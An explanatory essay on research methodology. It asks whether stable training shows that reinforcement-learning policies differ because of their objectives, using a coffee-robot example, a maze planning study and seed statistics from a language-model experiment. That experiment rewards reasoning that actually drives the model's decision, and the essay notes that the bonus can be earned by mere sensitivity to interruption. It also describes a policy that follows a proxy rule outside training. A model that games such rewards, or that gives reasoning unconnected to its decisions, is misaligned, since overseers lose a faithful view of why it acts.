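# Stable Training as Evidence That Policies Differ Because of Their Objectives

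## What is being claimed when a difference is put down to the objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. Researchers often train agents under two different scoring rules, see them behave differently, and conclude that the scoring rules are the reason. In the maze experiment in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), for example, methods that place no value on gaining information do not go to look at a cue. A sceptic can answer that training is erratic and that the difference may be an accident. The common defence is that training was stable, meaning that the training curves flattened and the same difference came back when the researchers changed the size of the learning steps, trained for longer or started again with other random numbers.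 How well this defence supports the conclusion depends on what "the reason" means, and the phrase can stand for at least four claims of quite different strength.

### A robot with a cup of coffee

Take a simulated office in which a robot carries coffee from the kitchen to a desk. The short route takes four steps and crosses a ramp, where the robot spills the coffee on one trip in ten. The long route takes eight steps and has no ramp.

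The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from where it stands. After each action the environment sends back a number, the *reward*: here −1 for every step, and +20 for reaching the desk, spill or no spill. Adding up the rewards of one trip gives the *return*. (Many researchers count later rewards for less than earlier ones. The coffee robot can do without that.)

An *objective* is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Here it is the expected return, which is the average return over a very large number of trips with the same policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, writes the expected return of a policy π as J(π). The *optimal policy* is the π with the largest J(π).

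Now let there be two objectives. Objective A counts only steps and delivery, so the short route is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and the long route 20 − 8 = 12. Objective B also subtracts a penalty for each spill. Since the robot spills on a tenth of its trips over the ramp, the short route loses a tenth of the penalty on average, and which route is best depends on how large the penalty is:

| Objective | Short route | Long route | Best |
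|---|---|---|---|
| A (no penalty) | 16 | 12 | short |
| B, penalty 30 | 13 | 12 | short |
| B, penalty 40 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| B, penalty 60 | 10 | 12 | long |

A reinforcement-learning algorithm has the robot make trips and records which actions led to which returns. After each trip or batch of trips, it shifts the policy a little towards the actions that did better than expected. Over thousands of trips, these shifts add up to a new policy.

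The *learning rate* sets how large each shift is. The *budget* is the amount of training, counted for instance in steps or trips. Both are *settings*, a term that covers everything the researchers choose apart from the objective, including the algorithm and the size of the neural network. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the network's initial weights and when the robot tries something at random. A *run* is one complete training with one objective, one choice of settings and one seed. Runs that differ only in their seeds can still end in different places. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two main causes to nature and nurture, because agents begin with different random weights and then have different experiences.

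The *loss*, the number that the algorithm reduces at each update, is easy to confuse with the objective. Very often it measures the error in the algorithm's own predictions of return. A robot that only takes the long route can learn to predict its return of 12 with a loss near zero, although its training has provided no information about the short route.

### Four claims

Suppose one robot trained under A takes the short route and one trained under B takes the long route. These two runs are very little evidence that the objective caused the difference. In an earlier draft of their guide, Patterson and colleagues treat a single run as one draw from a distribution, and they want researchers to randomise over the differences between individual agents before attributing a behaviour to a class of algorithms. The same caution applies to attributing a behaviour to an objective.

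The *assignment claim* is the most modest. It is the claim that, under these settings, changing the objective changes the distribution of learned policies, whatever the mechanism. If nineteen of twenty runs under A end on the short route and only one of twenty under B does, the assignment claim is well supported. This resembles the result of a drug trial in which researchers assigned the treatment, everything else was equal apart from chance, and the outcomes differed.

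The *robustness claim* adds that the assignment claim holds across a stated range of settings. It can be false even when the assignment claim is true. Suppose the penalty is 60 and the robots learn their different routes at a learning rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.001, with the same budget, the policy hardly changes from its starting point, and robots under both objectives take either route about equally often, so the difference disappears. It is reasonable to exclude these robots as undertrained, but doing so narrows the range of settings, which is why a robustness claim means little without a stated range.

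According to the *optimum claim*, each policy behaves as it does because its objective ranks that behaviour highest. Many algorithms make the agent take occasional random actions during training so that it keeps trying things. Suppose the coffee robot does this on one step in ten, and a random move on the ramp tips the cup, so that in training it spills on one trip in five instead of one in ten. The researchers switch off the random moves when they test the finished policy. Suppose also that the penalty for a spill is 30. Under B, the short route then returns 16 − 6 = 10 on average in training, against 12 for the long one (ignoring the occasional step that random moves waste on either route). An algorithm that compares the routes by their training returns therefore settles on the long route at any sensible learning rate, with any ample budget and from practically any seed. Under A, spills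 carry no penalty, so it settles on the short route as before. The assignment claim is therefore true, and the robustness claim is true over a wide range. The optimum claim is false, because without random moves, as in the test, objective B ranks the short route first, at 16 − 3 = 13 to 12.

The last claim is the *goal claim*, that the policy goes on pursuing its objective in situations unlike training. With the penalty back at 60, the long route is best under B, and the trained robot takes it. If the long route begins at the kitchen's left-hand door, the rules "leave by the left-hand door" and "keep off the ramp" produce the same trips, so training gives no reason to prefer either. If somebody then moves the ramp to the left-hand route, a robot with the first rule will walk over it. The goal claim was false of this robot even before the ramp moved, although the optimum claim was true in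 the office where it trained.

A well-known case from backgammon is similar. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto remark that TD-Gammon, an exceptionally skilled program, might play very badly in positions that never occur in games against experts. Bad moves in positions it never reaches do not lower its expected return.

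The four claims are not strictly ordered by strength. In the example with the two learning rates, the robots trained at 0.1 had each found the best route for their objective, so the optimum claim was true even though the robustness claim failed over the wider range. A researcher can therefore be right about why two policies differ even if other learning rates might not have produced those policies.

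### Splitting measured behaviour into four parts

It helps to have a number for behaviour. Let b be the share of test trips on which the robot takes the short route. Write o for the objective, h for the settings and s for the seed. The behaviour measured after one run is then

b(o, h, s) = b\*(o) + d(o) + e(o, h) + n(o, h, s)

The first term, b\*(o), is the behaviour of the objective's optimal policy. To get the others, fix a range of settings and imagine training at every point of it with every seed:

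- d(o) is the gap between b\*(o) and the average behaviour over all those runs. This is the *systematic optimisation error*, the part of the miss that recurs in run after run.
- e(o, h) is the further gap between that overall average and the average at the particular settings h.
- n(o, h, s) is what remains, the departure of a single run from the average at its own settings. This is the *training noise*. Colas and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, model an algorithm's performance in much the same spirit, as a random variable of which each run gives one value.

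If one run in twenty under B ends on the short route and the others end on the long one, the average is 0.05. The short-route run has a noise term of +0.95, and each of the others has −0.05. By construction, n averages to zero over the seeds and e averages to zero over the range of settings.

The formula is bookkeeping. It assumes nothing about how training works and so it cannot be wrong, but it does show which quantities an experiment can get at. Train under A and under B at the same settings h, average over very many seeds, and the difference between the two averages is

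[b\*(A) − b\*(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + [e(A, h) − e(B, h)]

More seeds reduce the noise left in the averages, with four times as many runs halving its typical size. Training again at many different settings (a *sweep*) reveals e, and averaging over the sweep removes it. This leaves the sum of the first two brackets. The measurements can't separate the two, because adding 0.3 to b\*(B) and subtracting 0.3 from d(B) would leave every measurement in every run unchanged. To separate them, researchers need some knowledge of b\* that does not come from watching the trained policies behave. For the coffee robot, the table of returns provides it.

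With a penalty of 60, b\*(A) is 1, b\*(B) is 0, and both errors are zero, so the measured difference is 1. With a penalty of 30 and the random moves on the ramp, b\*(A) and b\*(B) are both 1, but the error is zero under A and −1 under B, so the measured difference is again 1. A researcher who saw only the routes could not tell the two cases apart, however many seeds and learning rates the data covered.

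What counts as d and what counts as e depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary. If the sweep had included the rate of random moves, some runs under B would have switched to the short route as the rate fell, and part of the error would have shown up in e. A sweep can expose an error that depends on the settings it covers, but an error common to the whole range stays in d.

If d(A) equals d(B), the errors cancel, and the measured difference is the true difference between the optima, even though neither policy is optimal and the optimum claim as stated is still false of each. It would be unwise to count on this, because a new objective changes the rewards, and so changes the trips the robot makes and the experience it learns from. In the coffee example, the random moves were the same under both objectives, but they made the algorithm go wrong only under the one that penalized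 spills.

Theorists have for some time counted imperfect optimisation as a separate source of error. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) gives a framework that accounts for its effect on learning algorithms. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the now standard split of a trained network's shortfall into approximation error (the best network of the chosen kind is not good enough), statistical error (the data are a finite sample) and optimisation error. It defines optimisation error as the gap between the trained network's average loss on its data and the lowest average loss that any network of its kind could reach on the same data. The d used here is related to optimisation error, but it measures behaviour instead of loss and includes every recurring shortfall, even one that comes from too small a network.

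The second difference matters because a comparison between objectives is usually about how the policies act, and a policy can come close to the best score while acting nothing like the best policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes *regret* as the difference in expected reward between an agent's policy and a reference policy. Against the optimal policy, the robot on the long route with a penalty of 30 has a regret of only one point (13 − 12), which most engineers would call a good result. Yet its behaviour is as far from the optimal policy's as b can measure.

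Jiao and colleagues also note that many analyses assume perfect minimisation, which sets the optimisation error to zero. Researchers who infer the optimum claim from stable runs make a similar assumption, usually without stating it. In a small maze it may well be true, and they can check it by computing the best policy. In larger problems the assumption is harder to justify. Sutton and Barto write that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. They give the example of backgammon, which has about 10^20 states and would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years to solve exactly.

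### Why "objective or noise" is a false choice

People often infer from stable training that the objectives made the policies differ. They reason that either the objectives or training noise caused the difference, and that it can't be noise because the difference recurs with every seed.

If "the objectives did it" means the assignment claim, the conclusion holds, because the researchers only had to rule out noise, and repeated seeds do that. Ruling out noise doesn't establish the optimum claim, because a training method can miss an objective's best policy in the same way every time. With a penalty of 30, changing the objective from A to B did cause the robots to change routes, but this was because of how spill penalties interact with random moves on a ramp, not because of how the two routes rank.

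The two readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if an improved training method stopped random moves from distorting the returns. The robots would still take different routes with a penalty of 60, but the difference would disappear with a penalty of 30. In that second case, a designer who had added the penalty to keep robots off ramps would find them back on the ramp after the upgrade.

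### When several policies are optimal

So far b\*(o) has been a single number, but it need not be. A problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards always has at least one optimal policy, as Sutton and Barto explain, but it may have many. These policies all achieve the same expected return from every state, but they can act differently. OpenAI similarly notes that when several actions share the highest value, an optimal policy may choose among them at random.

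With a penalty of 40, both of the coffee robot's routes are worth 12 under B, and so is any mixture of them, so every value of b from 0 to 1 is optimal. If all the runs under B end on the long route, each of those policies is optimal, but the objective does not explain the choice, since a robot on the short route would have scored just as well. Something in the settings or the starting weights broke the tie, and if it did so the same way each time, the result looks just like a preference for the long route.

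In such cases it is better to treat b\*(o) as a set of behaviours, and d(o) as the distance from the average behaviour to the nearest member of the set. The objective can then explain why a policy is in the set, but not where in the set it ended up. A difference between A and B follows from the objectives alone only if the two sets do not overlap. Here they overlap, because the short route is the only best policy under A and one of the best under B. Both robots could therefore have taken the short route and done equally well on their objectives.

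## The argument from stable training, step by step in one experiment

Active inference is a theory with roots in neuroscience that treats perception, learning and the choice of actions as one kind of probabilistic calculation. Planners built on it aim both to reduce uncertainty and to reach preferred outcomes. One of them, Sophisticated Inference, searches a tree of possible futures and works out a response for each branch. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Wouter Nuijten and Bert de Vries of Eindhoven University of Technology argue that a planner can have the same success without the tree search if it has a reason to seek information and its plans let later actions depend on what has happened by then. They tested this in a small maze and added an appendix on the stability of the optimisation, which gives the argument from stable training in a few lines. The maze is simple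 enough for a reader to check much of it by hand.

### The Reactivity Maze

The maze has seven locations. Five of them, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring, and the goal is at either 0 or 1. An *episode* is a single trip of at most five steps, and the agent starts each one without knowing where the goal is. It can find out by visiting the sixth location, the cue. The seventh is the safe sink, which the agent can enter but never leave.

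There is also a knob with settings from 0 to 4. At 4, the agent always lands on the ring location it chose. Each setting below 4 raises the probability that it falls into the sink instead by 1/4, so at 0 it always falls. Turning the knob takes a step and carries the risk of falling at the current setting. An agent that starts at 4 and turns the knob down at every step falls with probability 0, then 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so it is certain to be in the sink after five steps.

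The reward comes only at the end:

| How the episode ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| At the goal, knob at 4 | +1 |
| Elsewhere on the ring, knob at 4 | −1 |
| In the safe sink | +0.33 |
| Outside the sink, knob below 4 | −0.33 |

An agent that keeps the knob at 4 and guesses between locations 0 and 1 gets +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages 0. The sink gives 0.33 without any guessing. Visiting the cue first is better still. The first step takes the agent to the cue, the second puts it back at a random place on the ring, and the third takes it to the goal for +1. Nuijten and de Vries slightly penalized visiting the cue by giving that action a prior probability about 9% lower than the others.

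### Three objectives

All three objectives in the comparison are versions of *variational free energy*, a quantity the planner tries to make small. The planner adjusts q, a probability distribution over complete futures. Each future includes where the agent will be, what it will do, what it will observe and where the goal is. The planner compares q with p, the known rules of the maze, and with p̂, a distribution that gives preferred endings higher probability.

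The *marginal objective* is the average, under q, of log[q / (p × p̂)]. It is small when q concentrates on futures that are both likely under the rules and well liked. Its known weakness is optimistic inference, because minimizing it amounts to inferring what probably happens given that things turn out well. The resulting plan can rely on luck. For example, someone who reasons this way about a lottery assumes they will win and overvalues the ticket.

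The *planning objective* adds a correction that Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) derived in *What type of inference is planning?* For each step it adds H(state, action) − H(state), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This difference is the uncertainty about the action once the state is known. The marginal objective rewards a plan for leaving its actions undecided, and the correction removes exactly that reward. The correction is meant to stop the planner from treating noise in the environment as something it can control, and it does not reward gathering information.

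The *active objective* starts again from the marginal objective and multiplies in *epistemic priors*, extra weights that favour plans that keep many future states open, states with predictable observations and, most importantly in this maze, observations that carry information about the hidden goal. These weights depend on q, which the planner adjusts at the same time. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), a companion study with the same three objectives and nearly the same maze, describes this as a fixed-point problem in which q has to minimise a free energy that q itself helps to define.

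The active objective includes the information terms but leaves out the planning correction, so it differs from the planning objective in two respects. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show that the two corrections are separate terms and that full planning of this kind needs both. In the maze, comparing the active objective with the marginal objective, rather than with the planning objective, isolates the information terms. No condition in the experiment combines the two corrections.

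### Planning in a known model

Before each action, the program plans three actions ahead by adjusting q with 1,000 updates of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. The agent takes the most probable first action, observes where it lands and plans again. Nuijten and de Vries ran 100 episodes for each method.

"Training" here means optimising a plan, not learning from experience. The coffee robot had to make thousands of trips to find out what its routes were worth, whereas this program has the rules of the maze from the start and lacks only the position of the goal. It optimises a new plan before every action, so one episode can contain five optimisation runs. The policy is the rule that results from this replanning.

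In reinforcement learning, an agent may ignore a cue because it never tried it often enough to learn its use. That can't be the explanation here, because the cue and its effects are in the model before the first update. Training also adds no noise from sampled experience, so the only remaining sources of noise are any randomness in the starting values of q and the agent's luck in the maze.

The loss is also easier to interpret because it is the free energy itself, whereas in much of reinforcement learning it is a prediction error. A falling curve therefore shows progress on the objective, though it can still level off at a plan that is only better than similar plans. Each optimisation covers three actions, but an episode can last five, so the policy an objective ranks highest comes from choosing the best three-action plan again at every step.

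### What the agents did

| Objective | Visited the cue | Reached the goal, knob at 4 | Ended in the sink | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.330 |
| Planning | 0% | 44% | 0% | −0.120 |
| Active | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0.967 |

The averages agree with the percentages. Under the planning objective, 44 episodes at +1 and 56 at −1 give 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, so every episode that missed the goal ended at a wrong place on the ring with the knob still at 4. The 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from 34% to 54%, which includes the 50% that guessing between two locations would produce. Under the active objective, two episodes failed, and the mean of 0.967 fits only if one ended at −1 and the other at −0.33. Sophisticated Inference, which uses tree search, visited the cue in every episode and reached the goal in 95% of them.

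For cue visits the contrast could hardly be larger, with 100 episodes out of 100 under one objective and none under the other two.

### The argument in the appendix

Nuijten and de Vries report four diagnostics for these objectives: the loss during optimisation, and the effects of changing the learning rate, the number of updates and the seed. The loss fell smoothly under all three objectives, and the behaviour stayed qualitatively the same across the learning rates and numbers of updates they tried. Across seeds, the marginal objective consistently produced a policy that went to the sink, the active objective one that went to the cue and then the goal, and the planning objective one that avoided both the cue and the sink. They conclude that the differences "reflect differences in the objective, not failures of optimization".

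Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Under each objective, the loss falls smoothly and levels off.
2. Under each objective, the behaviour is qualitatively the same at every learning rate tested.
3. It is also the same at every budget tested.
4. It is the same again with different seeds.
5. The three conditions share one optimiser, one planning procedure and one class of policies, and differ only in the objective.
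6. If a difference in behaviour persists through all of this, it comes from the objective and not from a failure of optimisation.
7. So the agents behave differently because of their objectives.

The fifth premise comes from the main text and is a deliberate part of the design. The conclusion depends on the sixth premise, which is unstated.

Repeated seeds (premise 4) support the assignment claim by making training noise an unlikely source of the difference. Premise 5 probably supports the claim more strongly than any diagnostic does. If the active objective had been trained with a different optimiser or a more flexible class of policies, no number of seeds could have shown which change mattered.

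The two sweeps in premises 2 and 3 support the robustness claim, but Nuijten and de Vries do not state in the text which learning rates and budgets they tried or how many seeds they used. "Every learning rate tested" could therefore mean three neighbouring values or a hundredfold range. They also omit the learning rate of the main experiment and report the sweeps' outcomes in words. Readers who want the numbers have to turn to the plots or the experiment code, which is in a public repository.

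The companion study gives more detail about its own runs, which used its own version of the maze. Nuijten and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1 and used five seeds, and policies trained with the active objective reached the goal in every episode across these runs. Training for 100 updates was enough to achieve this. A similar result in the later experiment is therefore quite plausible, although the two studies use different classes of policies.

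The loss curves of premise 1 count against one way the optimum claim could fail, which is that the program stopped while the plan was still improving quickly. They do not establish any of the four claims. A second figure shows much the same pattern in four situations, with the goal known or unknown and the knob high or low. This similarity is not good evidence for the goal claim, which is about situations unlike training, because all four situations belong to the same maze and the curves record how the optimisation went, not what the agent did.

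That leaves the optimum claim, about what each objective ranks highest. None of the diagnostics test this claim. The study's best evidence for it is that the agent's behaviour matches the reasons for building each objective. The active objective contains a term that rewards information about the hidden goal, and the agent visits the cue to get that information only when the term is present. Nuijten and de Vries had a theory that predicted this pattern, which is considerably stronger evidence than a difference explained afterwards. If a fault in the optimiser were producing the cue visits, it would be a strange coincidence for the fault to appear exactly where the theory predicts them.

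As with the coffee robot, premise 6 holds for the assignment claim but not, as a general rule, for the optimum claim. The companion study contains a counterexample. Nuijten and colleagues also ran the objectives in a T-maze, where the agent starts at a junction with a reward hidden in the left or right arm and a cue below. Neither the marginal nor the planning objective led the agent to the cue. Under each objective, the agent kept choosing the same arm, but the arm differed between the two objectives, which gave success rates of 48% and 52%. This difference recurred across 200 episodes with the optimiser held fixed. The researchers called it a "numerical artifact of the optimization", and they were surely right, because both arms are equally good until the agent sees the cue. They could tell this from their knowledge of the task. The recurrence alone would have suggested that the difference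 came from the objectives.

### Changing the class of policies

So far the class of policies has been fixed. Nuijten and de Vries also did the reverse, keeping the active objective and restricting the policies. In the restricted version, q can still represent how future states depend on one another and on the goal's position, but future actions must be independent of those states and of the goal's position. The planner can schedule "move two places along the ring" for the third step, but not "go to the goal from wherever the second step leaves me".

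The agent still visited the cue in every episode, but its success rate fell from 98% to 1%. It ended in the sink in 43% of episodes, and its mean reward was −0.06. If every episode ended in one of the four ways that carry a reward, these figures imply that about 52% ended outside the sink with the knob turned down, and about 4% at a wrong location with the knob at 4. So in roughly half the episodes, the agent collected the information it needed but finished with less reward than the sink would have given.

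Turning the knob down makes sense for a planner that can't take its future reactions into account. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built the original version of the environment to show this. In their version the goal is known, and the top setting of the knob gives the agent full control. Lower settings make the agent more likely to land on the goal whatever it does, but for a smaller reward. Their own planner, which can take future reactions into account, kept the knob at the top and earned 1.0. Another planner, which had the same reward but evaluated fixed sequences of actions, spent its first five moves turning the knob down and earned 0.33, even though it planned again after every move.

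The behaviour therefore depends on the permitted class of policies as well as on the objective. This is half of Nuijten and de Vries's thesis, but their appendix does not address how it affects the argument from stable training. The diagnostics there cover the three main objectives but not the restricted version. Suppose the restricted version had passed them all, with a smooth loss and a success rate near 1% for every seed and learning rate. By the reasoning of premise 6, the failure to reach the goal would then reflect the active objective. Yet the same objective leads to the goal 98% of the time when actions may depend on states. Measured against the best policy of any kind, the shortfall is a systematic optimisation error, and a sweep that never changes the class of policies will not reveal it. So the optimum claim must be that the objective ranks this behaviour highest *among the policies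 that the program can represent*.

The planning objective shows why that qualification is needed even in the main comparison. A planner that maximised expected reward, and kept track of what it would know at each point, would visit the cue without any bonus for doing so, because the information would raise its expected reward from 0.33 to +1. The planning objective never led to the cue, and this can't be explained just by saying that it places no value on information for its own sake.

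A likely explanation is the class of policies that all three objectives share. In that class, each later action can depend on the agent's state and on the true position of the goal. Nuijten and de Vries intend the goal's position to represent what the agent will have learned at the cue, but the formula does not record whether the agent has been there. A plan can therefore send the agent to the correct location on its third action without the detour to the cue. Unless the objective rewards information, visiting the cue adds nothing to the plan's score. The agent doesn't have to rely on what it actually knows until that third action becomes the next one, and by then it can only guess.

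In the earlier companion study, later actions could depend on the agent's state but not on the position of the goal. Both studies used the same planning objective, optimiser, three-action horizon and 1,000 updates, but the prior penalty on the cue was slightly larger in the companion study. Nuijten and colleagues found that the planning objective led to the sink in 64% of 200 episodes and to the goal in 17%, compared with 0% and 44% in the later study. The earlier result was also reasonably steady, with a mean reward of 0.22 ± 0.05 over five seeds. Other details of the two programs may have contributed to the change. Even so, someone who had read only the earlier paper could have cited stable optimisation as evidence that the planning objective makes the sink attractive, and someone who had read only the later one could have cited it as evidence of the opposite.

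It is not obvious which of these policies the planning objective ranks higher. Nuijten and de Vries write that it produces correct instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves the agent's preferences. That is hard to square with a mean reward of −0.12 when the sink pays 0.33. One way to reconcile them starts from the general form of planning in Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which scores a policy by

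(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward, E is the average over chance events and λ is a positive number. As λ approaches zero, the score becomes the ordinary average reward. Larger values favour risk. At λ = 1, if the position of the goal counts as one of the chance events, a guess with the knob at 4 scores log[(e + 1/e)/2], or about 0.43, which beats the sink's 0.33. Below a λ of about 0.7, the sink wins.

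The objective may therefore rank guessing above the sink, or the guessing may be a recurring error. Which is true depends partly on how steeply the preferences rise with reward, and the text does not give that number for the maze. The four diagnostics could give the same results in either case. Computing the best plan exactly would settle the question, and this is feasible in a maze this small.

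## Repeating training with different random seeds

Unlike the planner in the Reactivity Maze, most reinforcement-learning agents do not optimise afresh during a test. Researchers usually train a policy once and freeze it, so however many episodes or questions they test it on, they are examining the product of a single training run.

Suppose a coffee robot trained under objective B takes the long route on all 10,000 of its test trips. The trips show clearly what this robot does, but they are only one observation of what training under B produces, because another seed might have produced a robot that takes the ramp. More trips with the same robot would not show whether that is the case.

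A short formula makes this exact. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between runs that share an objective and settings, and σ_item the standard deviation between test items within a run. If researchers average over R runs and test each one on m items of its own, the variance of their average is

σ_run² / R + σ_item² / (R × m)

A larger test reduces only the variance from sampling test items. With one run per objective, the variance between training runs stays at σ_run² however many items there are, and a single run gives no way to estimate σ_run. A significance test over items compares the measured difference with the item-sampling variance alone. This is suitable for a company choosing which of two finished models to release, but a claim about the objectives that produced them requires a test that treats the run as the unit of evidence.

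Researchers in reinforcement learning have worried about this for years. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call results in the field "notoriously sensitive" to the number of seeds, citing a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and others. Mendi and Bent (2026) say in *Why2Speak* that many recent studies still compare rewards using only one run per reward, and their own experiment shows how badly such comparisons can go wrong.

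### Two rewards for a model that can stay silent

Mendi and Bent trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model reads the conversation so far, writes some reasoning, and ends with a single token meaning "speak" or "stay silent". Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points.

They wanted the decision to depend on what the written reasoning contains. If it doesn't, a person who reads the reasoning learns little about why the model spoke. So they compared two rewards:

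- The *accuracy reward* is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.
- The *faithfulness reward* is the same, plus a bonus of 0.3 on a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision.

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Every run started from the same weights and used the same settings, so the reward was the only deliberate difference.

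To measure how much the model's decisions depend on its reasoning, Mendi and Bent had it decide again with only the first half of the reasoning, and then with the reasoning replaced by neutral filler text of the same length. Before any reinforcement learning, halving the reasoning changed 27.7% of the decisions and the filler changed 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, is the *dependence gap*. A positive gap means that half of the real reasoning keeps decisions closer to the originals than filler does, so the content must matter. The filler control is necessary because any disturbance to the format of the reasoning pushes this model towards speaking almost every time.

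The bonus has no such control. A model can earn it by becoming sensitive to any interruption, whatever the reasoning contains. Mendi and Bent suggest this as one reason the bonus did not do what they hoped. The experiment therefore tests how the bonus affects something close to, but not the same as, what it rewards.

They trained three runs with each reward:

| Reward | Seed | Dependence gap | p-value over test items |
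|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | +0.046 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy | 2 | −0.070 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy | 3 | +0.110 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Faithfulness | 1 | +0.080 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Faithfulness | 2 | +0.110 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Faithfulness | 3 | +0.063 | 0.0013 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where exactly one of the two manipulations changed the decision. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if both manipulations were equally likely to change a decision. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

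Under the accuracy reward, seed 1 gave a significantly positive gap and seed 2 a significantly negative one. These results are compatible because they describe two different trained models. The first depends on the content of its reasoning, while the second does better with filler than with half of its own reasoning. The test items establish both findings quite firmly, but they can't show how the accuracy reward affects dependence, because the same reward produced both models.

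If Mendi and Bent had trained only one run per reward, their conclusion would have depended on which two runs they got. Of the nine possible pairings, the faithfulness reward comes out ahead in six, by as much as 0.18, the accuracy reward comes out ahead in two, and one is a tie. With several hundred test items, most of these pairings would have looked like a clear finding.

Mendi and Bent treat the models' scores for decision quality as indistinguishable. They used macro-F1, which gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. The model scored 0.536 before reinforcement learning and 0.520 after training with the accuracy reward. Training with two versions of the faithfulness reward, which differed in how they removed the reasoning, gave scores of 0.549 and 0.500, one above and one below both other scores.

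### What six runs can show

The average gap is 0.029 under the accuracy reward and 0.084 under the faithfulness reward, a difference of 0.056. Welch's t-test divides this difference by its standard error, which it works out from the spread between runs without assuming that both rewards have the same spread:

t = 0.0557 / √(0.0912²/3 + 0.0238²/3) = 0.0557 / 0.0544 ≈ 1.02

The test has about 2.3 degrees of freedom, where the minimum with three runs on each side is 2. Degrees of freedom measure how much data supports the estimate of the spread. The p-value is about 0.4, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.15 to +0.27.

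That interval is wide in both directions. It includes zero, but also an improvement twice as large as the gap the model had before training. Mendi and Bent write that the bonus "does not measurably improve" the policy, and the data support this. Showing that the bonus has no effect at all would take many more runs.

Nearly all of the difference comes from one run. Without that run, which scored −0.070, the average for the accuracy reward would be 0.078, against 0.084 for the other reward. The run can't simply be dismissed as a failure, because an objective that sometimes produces such a run is different from one that never does. Three runs are too few to know how often it happens.

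A *permutation test* does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. Suppose three coffee robots trained under A all use the short route and three trained under B all use the long one. If the objective made no difference, all 20 ways of giving three of the six robots the label A would be equally likely. Only the actual labeling and its reverse separate the routes perfectly, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

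With three runs per objective, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the difference. With four per objective, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so a perfect separation gives 2/70, or about 0.029. Four per objective is thus the smallest equal-sized experiment that can pass the 0.05 threshold on this test. With five per objective, the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.008.

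For the dependence gaps, 10 of the 20 assignments give a difference at least as large as the real one, so p is 0.5. (Two runs had a gap of exactly +0.110, and swapping their labels gives the same difference again. The count includes that tie.)

A t-test can produce a very small p-value from three runs on each side if the groups are far apart compared with their spread. But it assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve. Three runs are too few to check that assumption well, and there is reason to doubt it because a training run may occasionally fail altogether. This may not matter much when the difference is huge. Few people would ask for more runs if three gave gaps near 0.03 and the other three gave gaps near 0.50.

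Pairing the runs by seed number does not help here either. The three differences are +0.034, +0.180 and −0.047, and t falls to 0.84. This is unsurprising even if both rewards used the same three seeds. Two runs with the same seed start alike, but once the rewards cause different updates, the models write different answers and learn from those.

All six runs ended with a smaller dependence gap than the +0.126 the model had before reinforcement learning, including the three that received a bonus for dependence. A comparison between rewards would miss this pattern. If each run had been equally likely to end above or below +0.126, all six would have fallen on the same side about 3% of the time. This is only suggestive, since the starting figure is a single measurement with its own error. But if the pattern holds up, the runs are better evidence about something both conditions shared than about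 the difference in reward.

### Whether the bonus made training steadier

The assignment claim is about the whole distribution of learned policies, so it can be true even if the average gap is the same under both objectives. The faithfulness reward might keep runs closer together. Its three gaps have a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.091 under the accuracy reward, and Mendi and Bent remark that their sign is more consistent. A reward that reliably prevented negative gaps would be useful even if it never raised the best ones.

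Three runs are too few to estimate a spread precisely, though. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation stretches from about half the measured value to more than six times it. That interval is 0.05 to 0.57 for the accuracy reward and 0.01 to 0.15 for the faithfulness reward, so the two overlap.

The ratio of the two variances is 14.7, but two groups of three runs from the same normal distribution would show a ratio at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The ratio would have to exceed 39 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The difference in variance also depends on the same single run as before, because the other two accuracy runs have a standard deviation of only 0.045.

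If the fourfold difference in standard deviation is real, about seven runs per reward would probably be enough to detect it, far fewer than comparing the averages would require.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let D be the difference between two objectives that researchers want to be able to detect, s the standard deviation between runs, and n the number of runs per objective. The standard error of the measured difference is s√(2/n). To have a good chance of a significant result, D must be several standard errors: z_a for the significance threshold plus z_b for the chance of success. For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and a success rate of 80%, known as the *power* of the experiment, these are 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for n gives

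n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / D²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works this out for the spread he measured between his own training runs on language models, about 5 percentage points:

| Difference to detect | Runs per objective |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
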